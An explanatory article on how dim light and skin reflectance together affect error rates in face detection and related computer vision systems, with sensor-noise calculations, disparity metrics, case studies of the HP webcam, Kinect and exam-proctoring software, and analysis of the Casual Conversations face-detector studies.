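# Dim light, skin tone and error rates in computer vision

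## How light and skin reflectance shape an image, and what a widening gap means

Computer vision software extracts information from images, for example to find the face in a video call, spot a pedestrian in front of a car, or compare a traveller with a passport photograph. It tends to make more mistakes in poor light, and many systems also make more mistakes on people with darker skin. These two problems may compound each other, because a dark face in a dark room reflects very little light to the camera. If they do, dim light adds more errors for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, rather than adding errors equally for everyone.

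Audits by skin type go back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned women. Later tests, which Howard, Sirotin and Tipton (2020) listed in a presentation for the US Department of Homeland Security, had mixed results. Detectors performed worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, and some cameras gave lower face-matching scores to people whose skin reflects less light. But one team altered the lightness of faces in photographs and found no effect on gender classification, and another found that a higher rate of false matches among Black subjects was not linked to skin type.

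### From light to pixel values

A picture of a face begins with illumination, the light falling on the face, which is measured in lux. The skin absorbs some of this light and reflects the rest, and the share it reflects is called its reflectance. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)*, assembled reflectance measurements from more than 2,000 people. Operators held a small instrument gently against the skin, which shut out room light, and compared the reflected light with that from a white reference tile. Much of the variation in reflectance between people comes from the pigment melanin. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, put the melanin content of Black skin at roughly three to six times that of white skin. Melanin absorbs blue light more strongly than red,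 so the difference between two faces should be largest in a camera's blue pixels.

The signal that reaches the sensor is illumination times reflectance, scaled by a constant for the lens. Halving the illumination halves the signal from every face, but the ratio between a lighter and a darker face doesn't change. With a perfect sensor, software could undo the dimming by multiplying the image by two.

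Real sensors count photons, and photons arrive at random. A pixel that should collect 100 of them will collect 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. Engineers call this scatter shot noise. Its typical size is the square root of the expected count: 10 for a count of 100, 20 for a count of 400. The circuits that convert the pixel's charge into a number add read noise, which is about the same for a bright pixel as for a dark one. A common approximation, which *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) also uses, is that the variance of the two together (the square of the typical noise) rises in a straight line with the signal. For L incoming photons, a reflectance R and a read noise of σ electrons, and with each photon yielding one electron, this gives

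signal-to-noise ratio = LR / √(LR + σ²).

A signal-to-noise ratio of 20 means a pixel's value has a random error of about 5%. At a ratio of 1, the noise is as large as the signal.

In this example, a lighter face has a reflectance of 0.4, a darker face has a reflectance of 0.1, and the read noise is 5 electrons. With 1,000 incoming photons, the pixel receives 400 from the lighter face and 100 from the darker face, so the signal-to-noise ratios are 400/√425 and 100/√125. With 50 incoming photons, the pixel receives 20 and 5, and the ratios fall to 20/√45 and 5/√30. The table gives the results, along with those for a second pair of reflectances that the next paragraphs explain.

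| Incoming photons | Reflectances | Lighter face | Darker face | Lighter ÷ darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 19.4 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 and 0.11 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.32 and 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

So the darker face's relative disadvantage grows as the light falls. In bright light, shot noise dominates, and the lighter face leads by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of reflectances, here √4, or 2. In near darkness, read noise dominates, and the lead approaches its maximum, the full ratio, here 4. How much the lead grows in dim light depends heavily on the camera. With a read noise of 1 electron instead of 5, the dim-light values would be 4.4 and 2.0, and the lighter face's lead would grow only from 2.0 in bright light to 2.1 in dim light.

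The reflectances of 0.4 and 0.1 are a little further apart than those of typical faces. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, analysed about 14,500 of the archive's measurements and found that the average lightness of eight ethnic groups ranged from 39.6 to 63.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Those averages convert to reflectances of about 0.11 and 0.32 by the standard formula, and the lower half of the table uses this pair. The pattern is the same but milder. Individuals vary widely around their group's average, though, and a reflectance of 0.4 is well within the range of the lightest group. The archive covers dark skin less well and has no measurements from Africans living in Africa, so it may understate how dark skin can be.

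*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step how a camera processes the sensor's output. Exposure matters most. A longer exposure admits more photons and improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but risks blur if the person moves. Gain (the ISO setting on a camera) multiplies signal and noise together, so it brightens a face without improving that ratio. Real cameras set both automatically, which can hide or offset much of a fall in illumination.

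Phones often take a burst of frames and merge them. Averaging eight aligned frames of a still scene cuts the noise by a factor of √8, which would raise the dim-light signal-to-noise ratios of 3.0 and 0.9 to 8.4 and 2.6. Both ratios rise by the same factor, so the darker face's relative disadvantage stays the same. A single exposure eight times as long would raise the ratios to 11.8 and 5.0 and narrow that disadvantage, because the circuits would add their read noise once instead of eight times.

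Other errors shift readings consistently in one direction. A sensor in total darkness still outputs a small positive value, the black level, which the camera subtracts from each reading. If the camera's stored black level is slightly wrong, an offset remains. In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) traced much of the false colour in low-light pictures to this offset, which low-light processing amplifies, often a hundredfold or more. They found the effect was worst in the darkest parts of the picture. An offset of one electron is 5% of the lighter face's dim-light signal of 20 electrons, but 20% of the darker face's signal of 5.

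Finally, the camera applies a tone curve and rounds the result. The sensor may distinguish 1,024 to 16,384 levels, but the finished picture usually has only 256 per colour. If the camera simply scaled the signal to that range, with a white surface in good light at 255, the two faces would have values of 102 and 26 in good light and 5 and 1 in dim light. At a value of 1, an eye and a cheek would be almost indistinguishable. The standard tone curve, gamma encoding, avoids much of this loss by giving more of the levels to the dark end. Under the usual sRGB version, the same four signals become 170 and 89 in good light and 39 and 16 in dim light.

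These last numbers are pixel values in the finished image. They measure face brightness, which is a poor guide to image quality. If the camera raised the gain twentyfold before rounding, the dim faces would again average about 170 and 89, but their signal-to-noise ratios would still be 3.0 and 0.9. Noise-reduction software would then smooth away the grain and some of the facial detail.

### From noise to errors

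Error rates depend on the detector as well as on the signal-to-noise ratio of the skin. As a crude model, suppose a face detector succeeds whenever that ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, and that the ratios for the lighter and darker faces are 19.4 and 8.9 in good light and 3.0 and 0.9 in dim light. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds both faces in both lights, so there is no gap. With a threshold of 2, it finds both in good light but misses the darker face in dim light, as suspected. With a threshold of 5, it finds both in good light and misses both in dim light, so there is again no gap. With a threshold of 10, it already misses the darker face in good light, and dimming the light closes the gap by making it miss the lighter face too.

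The physics is the same in all four cases. Real detectors have no such sharp cut-off, and real people have a spread of reflectances, so the curves are smoother in practice. But dim light can still create a gap, leave it unchanged or close it, depending on how much margin the system had to begin with.

An image often contains more signal than a system needs, because the values above are for one pixel and a face close to the camera covers thousands. Averaging 100 pixels with independent noise raises the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, to about 30 and 9 even in the dim case. Errors that neighbouring pixels share, such as the black-level offset, do not average away. A small, distant face covers fewer pixels, so averaging helps much less. Clothing and background can also matter more than the reflectance of the face, as when a pedestrian detector finds someone from a pale coat or from the outline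 of legs against a lit road.

A gap in good light doesn't have to come from noise. Howard and colleagues list other possible causes, including the make-up of the training images, the design of the algorithm and the way people behave in front of the camera. If a detector misses darker faces because its developers trained it on few of them, we can't use the physics above to predict how much the gap will grow in dimmer light.

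Software that measures heart rate from video detects tiny colour changes in the skin as blood pulses beneath it, so clothing and body outline don't help. Chari, Kabra and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse R-PPG*, filmed 54 people and found that a standard method was off by an average of 3.94 beats per minute for light skin, 4.14 for medium skin and 6.20 for dark skin. They then tried a common remedy, which gives more weight to the parts of the face with a cleaner signal. It reduced the error for light skin by 0.08 beats per minute but increased the error for dark skin by 1.04, which suggests that correcting for noise can widen a gap. The study supports the link between melanin and a weak signal, but it doesn't show the effect of dim light because it had no dim-light condition (its three kinds of lighting gave similar errors).

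### How auditors sort skin and count errors

The most common way for audits to sort people by skin tone is the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. It was developed in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for white patients with psoriasis, and it used a questionnaire about how the patient's skin reacted to the sun. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later. Auditors usually have people assign the types by eye from photographs, but Vasudevan and colleagues point out that the types have no agreed colour palette. Howard and colleagues asked 363 volunteers for their own type and measured the lightness of their faces with a calibrated meter. Within each racial group, lightness changed relatively little from type to type.

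The Monk scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten reference tones for judging the appearance of skin, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) chose it as a compromise because it covers darker skin more finely than the Fitzpatrick scale but gives labellers fewer shades to choose from than an older 36-shade chart.

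Instruments give continuous values. Skin lightness, written L*, runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines L* with b*, which measures how yellow or blue a colour is:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees.

A higher angle means lighter skin. The lightest group average of Lu and colleagues (L* 63.5, b* 17.0) gives an angle of about 38 degrees, and the darkest (L* 39.6, b* 14.4) gives about −36 degrees. Software can also estimate L* and b* from a photograph, but the estimates vary with the light and the camera. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) reports that face lightness differed by an average of 21.7 units of L* between two devices.

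"Error" covers several events. A failure to detect means that the software finds no face or person where there is one. A failure to acquire is the broader case in which the system ends up without a usable face image, whether because the detector missed the face, the picture was too poor, or the person never looked at the lens. Once a face-matching system has an image, it can still make two kinds of error. A false non-match occurs when it treats images of the same person as images of different people, which keeps a legitimate traveller outside the gate. In a false match, it treats two people as the same person, and the wrong one may get through. Operators set how similar two images must be to count as a match, and a stricter setting reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a system can look better on one measure only because it has got worse on the other. Misclassification,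 the error in *Gender Shades*, occurs when the software finds the face but gives it the wrong label.

If an audit finds a gap in detection failures, that result is not evidence about false matches. Dim light could plausibly raise one error rate and lower the other.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Suppose an audit measures one kind of error in two groups. In good light, the system makes this error on 2% of people with lighter skin and 4% of people with darker skin. In dim light, the rates are 10% and 15%. The difference between the groups has grown from 2 to 5 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates has fallen from 2 to 1.5.

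| Measure | Good light (2% and 4%) | Dim light (10% and 15%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 5 points | wider |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.0 | 1.5 | narrower |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.59 | narrower |
| Ratio of success rates, lighter ÷ darker | 1.02 | 1.06 | wider |

The difference is one error rate minus the other, and the ratio is one divided by the other. The odds ratio is one group's odds of an error divided by the other's, where the odds are errors divided by successes. This gives (4/96) ÷ (2/98) in good light and (15/85) ÷ (10/90) in dim light. Many studies report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio when errors are rare, but the two differ more as errors become common.

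Relative measures can disagree with each other. The last row uses the same data as the second row but counts successes instead of failures, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. The odds ratio avoids this particular problem, because swapping errors for successes inverts the ratio without changing how far apart the groups are.

Absolute and relative disparities between two groups can move in opposite directions when both groups' rates rise or fall together. This effect is well known and not specific to cameras. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) show it for disease rates in *Measuring health disparities*. Dim light generally raises error rates for everyone, so the same can happen in computer vision.

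Statisticians call the change in the gap an interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for it in trials that test two treatments at once, and the same formulas apply here. As a difference, the interaction is 15 − 10 − 4 + 2, or 3 percentage points. As a ratio, it is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the relative gap has shrunk.

If lighting and skin tone did not interact, the dim-light error rate for darker skin would depend on how the effect of skin tone is measured: 12% if it always added 2 points, 20% if it always doubled the error rate, and about 18.5% if it always raised the odds by the same factor. The 15% in the example is above the first figure and below the other two. It is therefore correct to report that dim light increases the disparity, measured as a difference, or that it reduces the disparity, measured as a ratio.

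*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both cause an outcome, as light and skin tone can with errors, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If the difference in error rates between skin tones stays constant as the light dims, the ratio must change, and vice versa. Reporting that light and skin tone interact is therefore nearly uninformative without giving the scale and direction of the interaction.

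VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, weigh the arguments for each scale. There is a strong practical case for using the difference in an audit, because it counts the people affected. Among 1,000 users in each group, the system in the example fails 20 more people with darker skin than with lighter skin in good light, and 50 more in dim light. The system fails those 30 additional people whether the ratio rises or falls. The ratio is more useful for comparing systems with very different overall error rates, or for testing whether a cause changes both groups' error rates proportionally.

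The difference between two error rates can also mislead when both are close to 100%. A camera in near darkness might fail on 95% of people with lighter skin and 98% of people with darker skin. That gap is 3 points, smaller than the 5-point gap between 10% and 15%, only because an error rate of 95% has little room to rise. A gap is therefore easier to interpret alongside the two error rates that produced it.

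## Complaints about webcams, game sensors and exam software

Years before *Gender Shades*, users complained that cameras failed on dark skin. Three such disputes concern an HP webcam in 2009, Microsoft's Kinect game sensor in 2010, and software that watches students during online exams, which spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each case, the maker or an outside tester cited the lighting. Most of the evidence comes from a few people at a time, and the one larger study recorded where the light came from but not how bright it was.

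### HP's face-tracking webcam

According to eWeek, a two-minute video posted on YouTube on 10 December 2009 showed two co-workers trying out a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer. Its webcam software was meant to follow the user's face. International Business Times reported in *HP* that it followed Wanda, who is white, but stopped when Desi, who is Black, came into view. Desi, who seemed more amused than angry, concluded that HP computers were racist.

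Tony Welch, a social media strategist at HP, replied that the software used "standard algorithms" that measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose (The Register, 2009). He wrote that the camera might have trouble finding this contrast without enough light from the front.

A calculation shows how that could produce what Desi and Wanda saw. Suppose the area around the eyes reflects half as much light as the cheek. On a lighter face with a cheek signal of 20 units, the difference between the two areas is 10. On a darker face with a cheek signal of 5, it is 2.5. Software that requires a difference of 4 detects the lighter face and misses the darker one, but doubling the light on both faces lets it detect both. If the software compared the ratio of the two areas instead, both faces would have the same contrast and would differ only in noise. HP's explanation may be correct,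 but it also implies that darker-skinned users will need more light than lighter-skinned users.

Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* added that an overlit person with fair skin might have had the same problem. It also explained that the software missed Desi's face, which viewers could easily make out in the video, because such software saves computing power by discarding much of the detail before it analyses the picture.

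The magazine *Consumer Reports* then tested the webcam. It found that the camera needed light from the front and that people with more pigment in their skin seemed to have to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). A year later the magazine called the HP story a rumour it had "debunked", according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Kinect “not racist”*. That is hard to reconcile with its own result, because if darker-skinned users have to sit closer, then at some distances the webcam will track a lighter-skinned user and lose a darker-skinned one in the same room. Sitting closer may help because it makes the face larger in the picture or, if the screen is a main source of light, because it makes the face brighter. It is also unclear how much extra light Desi would have needed, and whether the webcam would then have tracked him as well as it tracked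 Wanda.

### Microsoft's Kinect

Kinect was a camera system for the Xbox 360 that let people play games by moving their bodies and could sign them in by recognising their faces. The video game website GameSpot tried it on its staff just before it went on sale in November 2010. GameSpot's *Kinect has problems recognizing dark-skinned users?* reported that the system recognised lighter-skinned employees on the first try. It recognised one dark-skinned employee inconsistently, never properly identified another, and had no trouble with a third. Body tracking, which the games mainly relied on, seemed to work equally well for everyone.

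GameSpot then repeated the test in different rooms and clothes. Kinect identified both of the affected employees at once. But when one of them changed from a light blue shirt to a black one, in the same room and lighting, it again failed to identify that employee after several attempts. It also failed to identify another darker-skinned colleague after four attempts. It did sign these employees in when they waved at the camera, whatever they were wearing.

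Microsoft replied that Kinect worked with all skin tones and that, as with any camera, "optimal lighting is best". *Consumer Reports* tested a Black player and a white player side by side at different light levels. The Daily Beast's *Debunked* quotes the magazine as finding that Kinect recognised both players at light levels typical of living rooms at night and neither when the testers turned the lights down. The magazine had not yet seen Kinect recognise only one of them, and concluded that the problem was low light and "not directly" skin colour.

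This was a better test than GameSpot's because both players were in the same light, but it could easily have missed a difference in how much light each player needed. Suppose the system needs a fixed amount of reflected light, and the darker face reflects a quarter as much as the lighter one. If the lighter face needs 5 lux, the darker face needs 20. Between those levels the system would recognise only the lighter-skinned player, but a tester who tried only 50 lux and then 3 would see it recognise both players and then neither. To rule out such a difference, the tester would have to lower the light in small steps and include more than one person of each skin tone, since Kinect had recognised one of GameSpot's dark-skinned employees immediately.

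The effect of the black shirt is hard for either side to explain, because neither the man's skin nor the room's lighting had changed. A shirt can alter how much light reflects onto the face and the camera's exposure, but GameSpot didn't test either. According to GamesRadar+'s *Consumer Reports fends off claims of Kinect being racist*, GameSpot stood by its observations and declined to say whether skin colour was the cause.

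### Exam software

Remote proctoring software records students through their webcams while they take an exam at home. Many versions look for a face before the exam starts, and flag moments during it when they can't find one. In the autumn of 2020 the law student Areeb Khan tried to sign in to a practice bar exam through ExamSoft's program Examplify and got a message that blamed poor lighting. He added lights and then moved to the brightest room in his apartment, the bathroom, but neither solved the problem. It took days of exchanges with customer service before he could sign in, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. ExamSoft answered that its identification process was unbiased. Another law student, Sergine Beaubrun, stood on a table with her face next to the ceiling light to take her mock exam, as Harwood reports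 in *Has Virtual Proctoring Gone Too Far?*

Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, searched the code of Proctorio, another exam program, for evidence beyond such anecdotes. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that Proctorio's face-detection files had the same names as those of OpenCV, a free software library, and gave identical results on the same faces. Satheesan ran the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race. The models failed to detect a face in 57% of images with Black faces and 40% of images with white faces.

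Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* objects that FairFace includes cartoons, children, side views and people hiding their faces, and that none of its pictures came from a webcam. This is a good reason to doubt that Proctorio would miss 40% of white students in an exam, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 17-point gap between Black and white faces, because unusable pictures would explain the gap only if they were more common among the images labelled Black. The failure rates don't simply follow skin tone, though, since the models failed on 35% of images with Southeast Asian or Indian faces, a lower rate than for white faces. Satheesan also did not sort the images by lighting, so the test can't distinguish failures caused by dim light from failures caused by the models.

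*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of real exams. It covers the reports that Respondus Monitor, a widely used program, produced for 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. A researcher rated each student's skin tone on an expanded Fitzpatrick scale, using a photograph the program had taken at the start. A second researcher rated 40 of the photographs and chose the same type only 47% of the time, though the two ratings were nearly always within one step of each other, so the team merged the six types into three groups.

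| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of any kind | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The program lost the faces of darker-skinned students for 22% of the exam on average, compared with 8% for lighter-skinned students. The researchers also watched the 298 students' videos that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12 videos, none of which showed a Black student, and found no significant differences between the groups in noise or in how often students moved out of view.

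The researchers found that light came from behind or from the side more often for students with darker and medium skin, and from the front more often for students with lighter skin (p = 0.03). They doubted that this could explain such large disparities. They also noted that flags showed no significant relationship with the direction of the light across all students, and that Black and white students did not differ significantly in lighting, although the program detected Black students' faces less.

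These checks make it less likely that lighting direction explains the whole gap, but they do not account for brightness. A student facing a weak desk lamp and a student facing a sunny window would both count as front-lit. The team also did not report the gap among front-lit students alone, which would have been a more direct test. They sorted students by skin tone using photographs taken in the students' own rooms, where dim light can make skin look darker. The disparity remained when students were grouped by self-reported race, which avoids this problem. The program flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85.

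### Robin Pocornie's case against VU Amsterdam

One complaint led to a ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decides discrimination complaints but can't make binding decisions or award damages. Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, said that Proctorio had trouble detecting her face and that she had to take exams with a lamp shining on it. She filed the complaint against the university with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation.

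In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim decision in her favour (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). Pocornie had reported messages that the room was too dark, and research had shown that such software generally performs worse on darker skin. The university replied that other students had trouble logging in too, and relied on an external audit done for Proctorio. But the audit was not public, and the university had supplied no figures on how long other students took to log in. The Institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, which shifted the burden of proof to the university, and gave it ten weeks to rebut the presumption.

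The university responded with log-in data and a statistical report by one of its own professors, which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticised in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). According to Proctorio's account of the data in its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie had taken 15 exams and got into each within a minute, except for one delay of two minutes. A chat transcript from that exam attributed the delay to her glasses, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them.

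Days before the final decision, the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws published its own test, in which Proctorio's face detection worked significantly worse on Black faces. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023), Proctorio again objected that none of the test images came from a webcam.

On 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated by using the software. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the Institute accepted that Pocornie's log-in problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. Given the pressure of the pandemic, it did not fault the university for failing to test the software for bias beforehand. But it found that the university had discriminated by taking seven months to deal with her complaint, and the university apologised. The ruling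 left open whether the software might discriminate in other cases, as Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) noted.

In DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate against black student* (2023), Pocornie replied that she had needed a lamp and her white fellow students had not. The log-in times do little to settle this. If the lamp was on, a quick log-in shows that the software could find her face with extra light, which she hadn't disputed. Proctorio gave no log-in times without the lamp. The log-in times also don't cover the exam itself, when she said the program logged her out several times. The glasses may not be a separate cause, since a lamp near the face can produce glare on the lenses. It would have been easy, and more informative, to put Pocornie and several white students in the same room and run the check with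 the lamp on and off.

Munyendo and Aviv (2026) surveyed 127 people who had taken proctored exams and found greater acceptance of every monitoring method than in a similar survey four years earlier. Acceptance does not measure how well proctoring software detects test takers' faces.

### "It was the light" as a defence

In its response to RTL Nieuws, Proctorio wrote that face detection depends on lighting for all users, whatever their skin colour. That can be true even if the software fails much more often for darker-skinned users. Suppose a program fails to detect 2% of lighter-skinned students and 20% of darker-skinned students in ordinary rooms, but 2% of both groups when they use a lamp. Lighting clearly matters, since the lamp removes the whole gap of 18 percentage points. But in an ordinary room, the program still fails to detect darker-skinned students ten times as often, and only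 they benefit from the lamp. Lighting causes the gap in this example, so pointing to lighting doesn't disprove it.

The defence is stronger if the two groups sat in different light. If darker-skinned students more often had a window behind them, their rooms would explain some of the gap, and the Louisville study found a hint of this. Whether an audit should adjust for such differences depends on its purpose. The defence also works if the product fails everyone at the same light level, as *Consumer Reports* believed Kinect did. It doesn't work for the HP video, because Desi and Wanda shared a room and a camera, or for Khan, because his problem persisted in the brightest room he had.

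Even when lighting is only the mechanism, it matters for choosing a remedy. If too little light reaches the sensor, a lamp, a longer exposure or a better camera would help anyone in a dim room. Retraining the software on more dark-skinned faces may achieve little if the picture no longer contains the detail it needs. If the fault lies in the training data, the gap should persist in good light, and telling students to buy lamps would not close it. Checking whether failures disappear under a lamp can therefore help a company decide what to fix.

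Someone still has to decide who should fix the problem, because how much light a product needs is partly a design choice. A webcam program that works in an ordinary bedroom for white users but not for Black users doesn't tolerate dim light well enough for some of its customers. Yoder-Himes and colleagues report that proctoring companies recommend extra lighting for students with darker skin. They object that these students learn from this advice, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently because of their skin, and that the stress could lower their marks.

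## Commercial face detectors on dim and bright videos

The complaints about webcams and exam software mostly involved a few people in rooms whose brightness nobody measured. A larger comparison became possible in April 2021, when Meta (then Facebook) released Casual Conversations, a set of 45,186 videos labeled for lighting and for each person's skin type. Researchers at the University of Maryland soon used it to test face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found more errors in dim videos and for darker skin, but the gap between skin types was smaller in dim light than in bright light. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that dim light doesn't widen the gap, mainly because the test couldn't count faces that the detectors had missed from the start.

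### The Casual Conversations dataset

The dataset shows 3,011 paid actors in five US cities, each talking in about 15 one-minute videos. Meta had filmed the videos for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots faked videos. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) describe how they added the labels. The actors gave their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each actor's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, using frames from videos in different lighting. The type with the most votes became the label, and an unsure rater's vote counted as half.

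According to Meta AI's *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021), annotators also marked whether each video had low ambient light. They judged this by eye rather than measuring it in lux, so a "dark" video could show a living room with one lamp or a room in near darkness.

According to Meta AI's *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021), the lighting labels are meant to help measure how models treat people with various skin tones in low light. But Hazirbas and colleagues reported results by skin type and by lighting separately. Their main test ran the five winning programs from the deepfake contest on 4,945 videos. The table shows each program's log-loss, a penalty that is largest when a program is confident and wrong.

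| Contest entry | Skin type I (lightest) | Skin type VI (darkest) | Bright videos | Dark videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.265 | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.202 | 0.179 | 0.163 |
| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.171 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.214 | 0.211 |

All five deepfake detectors did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, but four of them did slightly better on dark videos than on bright ones. Spotting a fake is a different task from finding a face, so this doesn't mean dim light helps face detectors.

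Hazirbas and colleagues also tested three programs that guess a person's gender. The most accurate, LightFace, had a precision of 62% for skin type IV and 42% for type V, but 44% for both bright and dark videos. Skin type again mattered far more than lighting. However, the team ran these programs only on faces that another program, DLIB, had already found, so the results exclude any darker faces that DLIB missed in dim rooms.

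### Three commercial detectors and five million images

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) examined skin type and lighting together in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*. They collected 66,662 images from four datasets, including 21,444 single frames from Casual Conversations, the only one of the four with labels for both skin type and lighting. They made 75 corrupted versions of each image, using 15 standard types of corruption at five levels of severity. The types include random noise, blur, artificial snow and fog, lower contrast and heavy file compression. In May 2021, they sent the originals and the corrupted versions, 5,066,312 images in total, to the three companies' services.

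None of the datasets came with boxes marking the faces, so the team compared the number of faces each detector found in the original image with the number it found in the corrupted copy. They counted any difference as an error. As a check, they drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found that their measure closely tracked a standard one (a correlation of 0.91).

On Casual Conversations, the error rate was 12.5% for dim images and 7.8% for bright ones. It was 9.7% for darker skin (types IV to VI) and 8.5% for lighter skin (types I to III). These rates are averages over all the corruptions and measure how often corrupting an image changed the number of faces found. They don't mean that the detectors miss 12.5% of people in dim rooms.

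Lighting had a much larger effect than skin type in all three services. In a regression that also accounted for age, gender and type of corruption, dim light multiplied the odds of an error by 2.5 for Google, 2.2 for Amazon and 1.9 for Microsoft, while darker skin multiplied them by 1.09, 1.17 and 1.07 respectively. Noise and some weather effects caused many more errors in dim images than in bright ones, but many other corruptions did not.

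Dooley and colleagues reported that the odds ratio between darker and lighter skin fell from 1.09 in bright images to 1.03 in dim ones. Their regression table gives 1.083 for bright images, and its other values can be converted into error rates for all four combinations:

| Images | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.6 points | 1.08 |
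| Dim | 14.0% | 14.3% | 0.3 points | 1.03 |
| All | 9.5% | 10.9% | 1.4 points | 1.17 |

The gap narrows whether it is measured as a difference or as an odds ratio, but both gaps are small, and so is the change between them. These error rates are also about a tenth higher than those in the paper's text. The mismatch is not explained in the paper, but it has little effect on the comparison between skin types.

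### Why the overall gap is larger than either part

The last row of the table looks wrong because the odds ratio for all images is 1.17, when it should apparently lie between the ratios for bright images (1.08) and dim ones (1.03). The rates in the text, 9.7% and 8.5%, also give an odds ratio outside that range, 1.16.

The reason is probably not that Dooley and colleagues "normalized" the variables in their main regressions. Normalizing can change what an odds ratio means, but they seem to mean only that they gave the categories the same names in every dataset. The odds ratios for bright and dim images also come from a separate regression, which simply compares one category with another.

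The overall error rates differ because the two groups had different shares of dim images. Of the 11,770 images of people with darker skin, 4,291 (36%) were dim, compared with 2,033 of the 9,674 images of people with lighter skin (21%). Dim images produce more errors for both groups, so the group with the larger share of them has a higher overall error rate, even if skin type makes no difference within either kind of lighting. This is an example of confounding, where the effect of one factor, here lighting, is mistaken for the effect of another that occurs with it, here skin type.

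If both groups had the same share of dim images as the whole sample, 29%, their overall error rates would be about 10.5% and 9.9%. The odds ratio would be 1.06, between the bright and dim values, and the gap in error rates would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.5. More than half of the overall gap between skin types in this test therefore comes from lighting.

That doesn't show that people with darker skin are more often in dim rooms. The team took at most 1,500 images for each combination of lighting, gender, skin type and age. This limit cut the bright images of both skin groups to similar numbers, but cut the dim images only for younger people with darker skin. The lighting labels may also be biased, because an annotator who sees a dark face on a screen may judge the room to be darker than it was. If that happened often, some of the "dim" images of darker-skinned people were well lit, which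 would make the gap in dim light look smaller than it was.

### Faces missed in the original image

The larger problem is that the test treats the detector's output on the original image as the truth. If a detector finds no face in a dim frame of a woman with dark skin, and also finds none in the 75 corrupted copies, the test records 75 successes because the outputs match.

Conversely, if a corruption brightens the picture enough for the detector to find her, the face count rises from zero to one, and the test counts the correct detection as an error.

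Missed faces could easily hide a widening gap. Suppose a detector missed the faces in 3% of the original dim images of people with darker skin, but in no other originals, and never found those faces in the corrupted copies. The error rates in the table would not change, so the measured gap would still fall to 0.3 points in dim light, and the measured odds ratio would also fall. But the detector would actually fail on 17.3% of the corrupted dim images of people with darker skin, against 14.0% for lighter skin. The true gap would grow from 0.6 points in bright light to 3.3 in dim light, and the true odds ratio would rise from 1.08 to 1.29.

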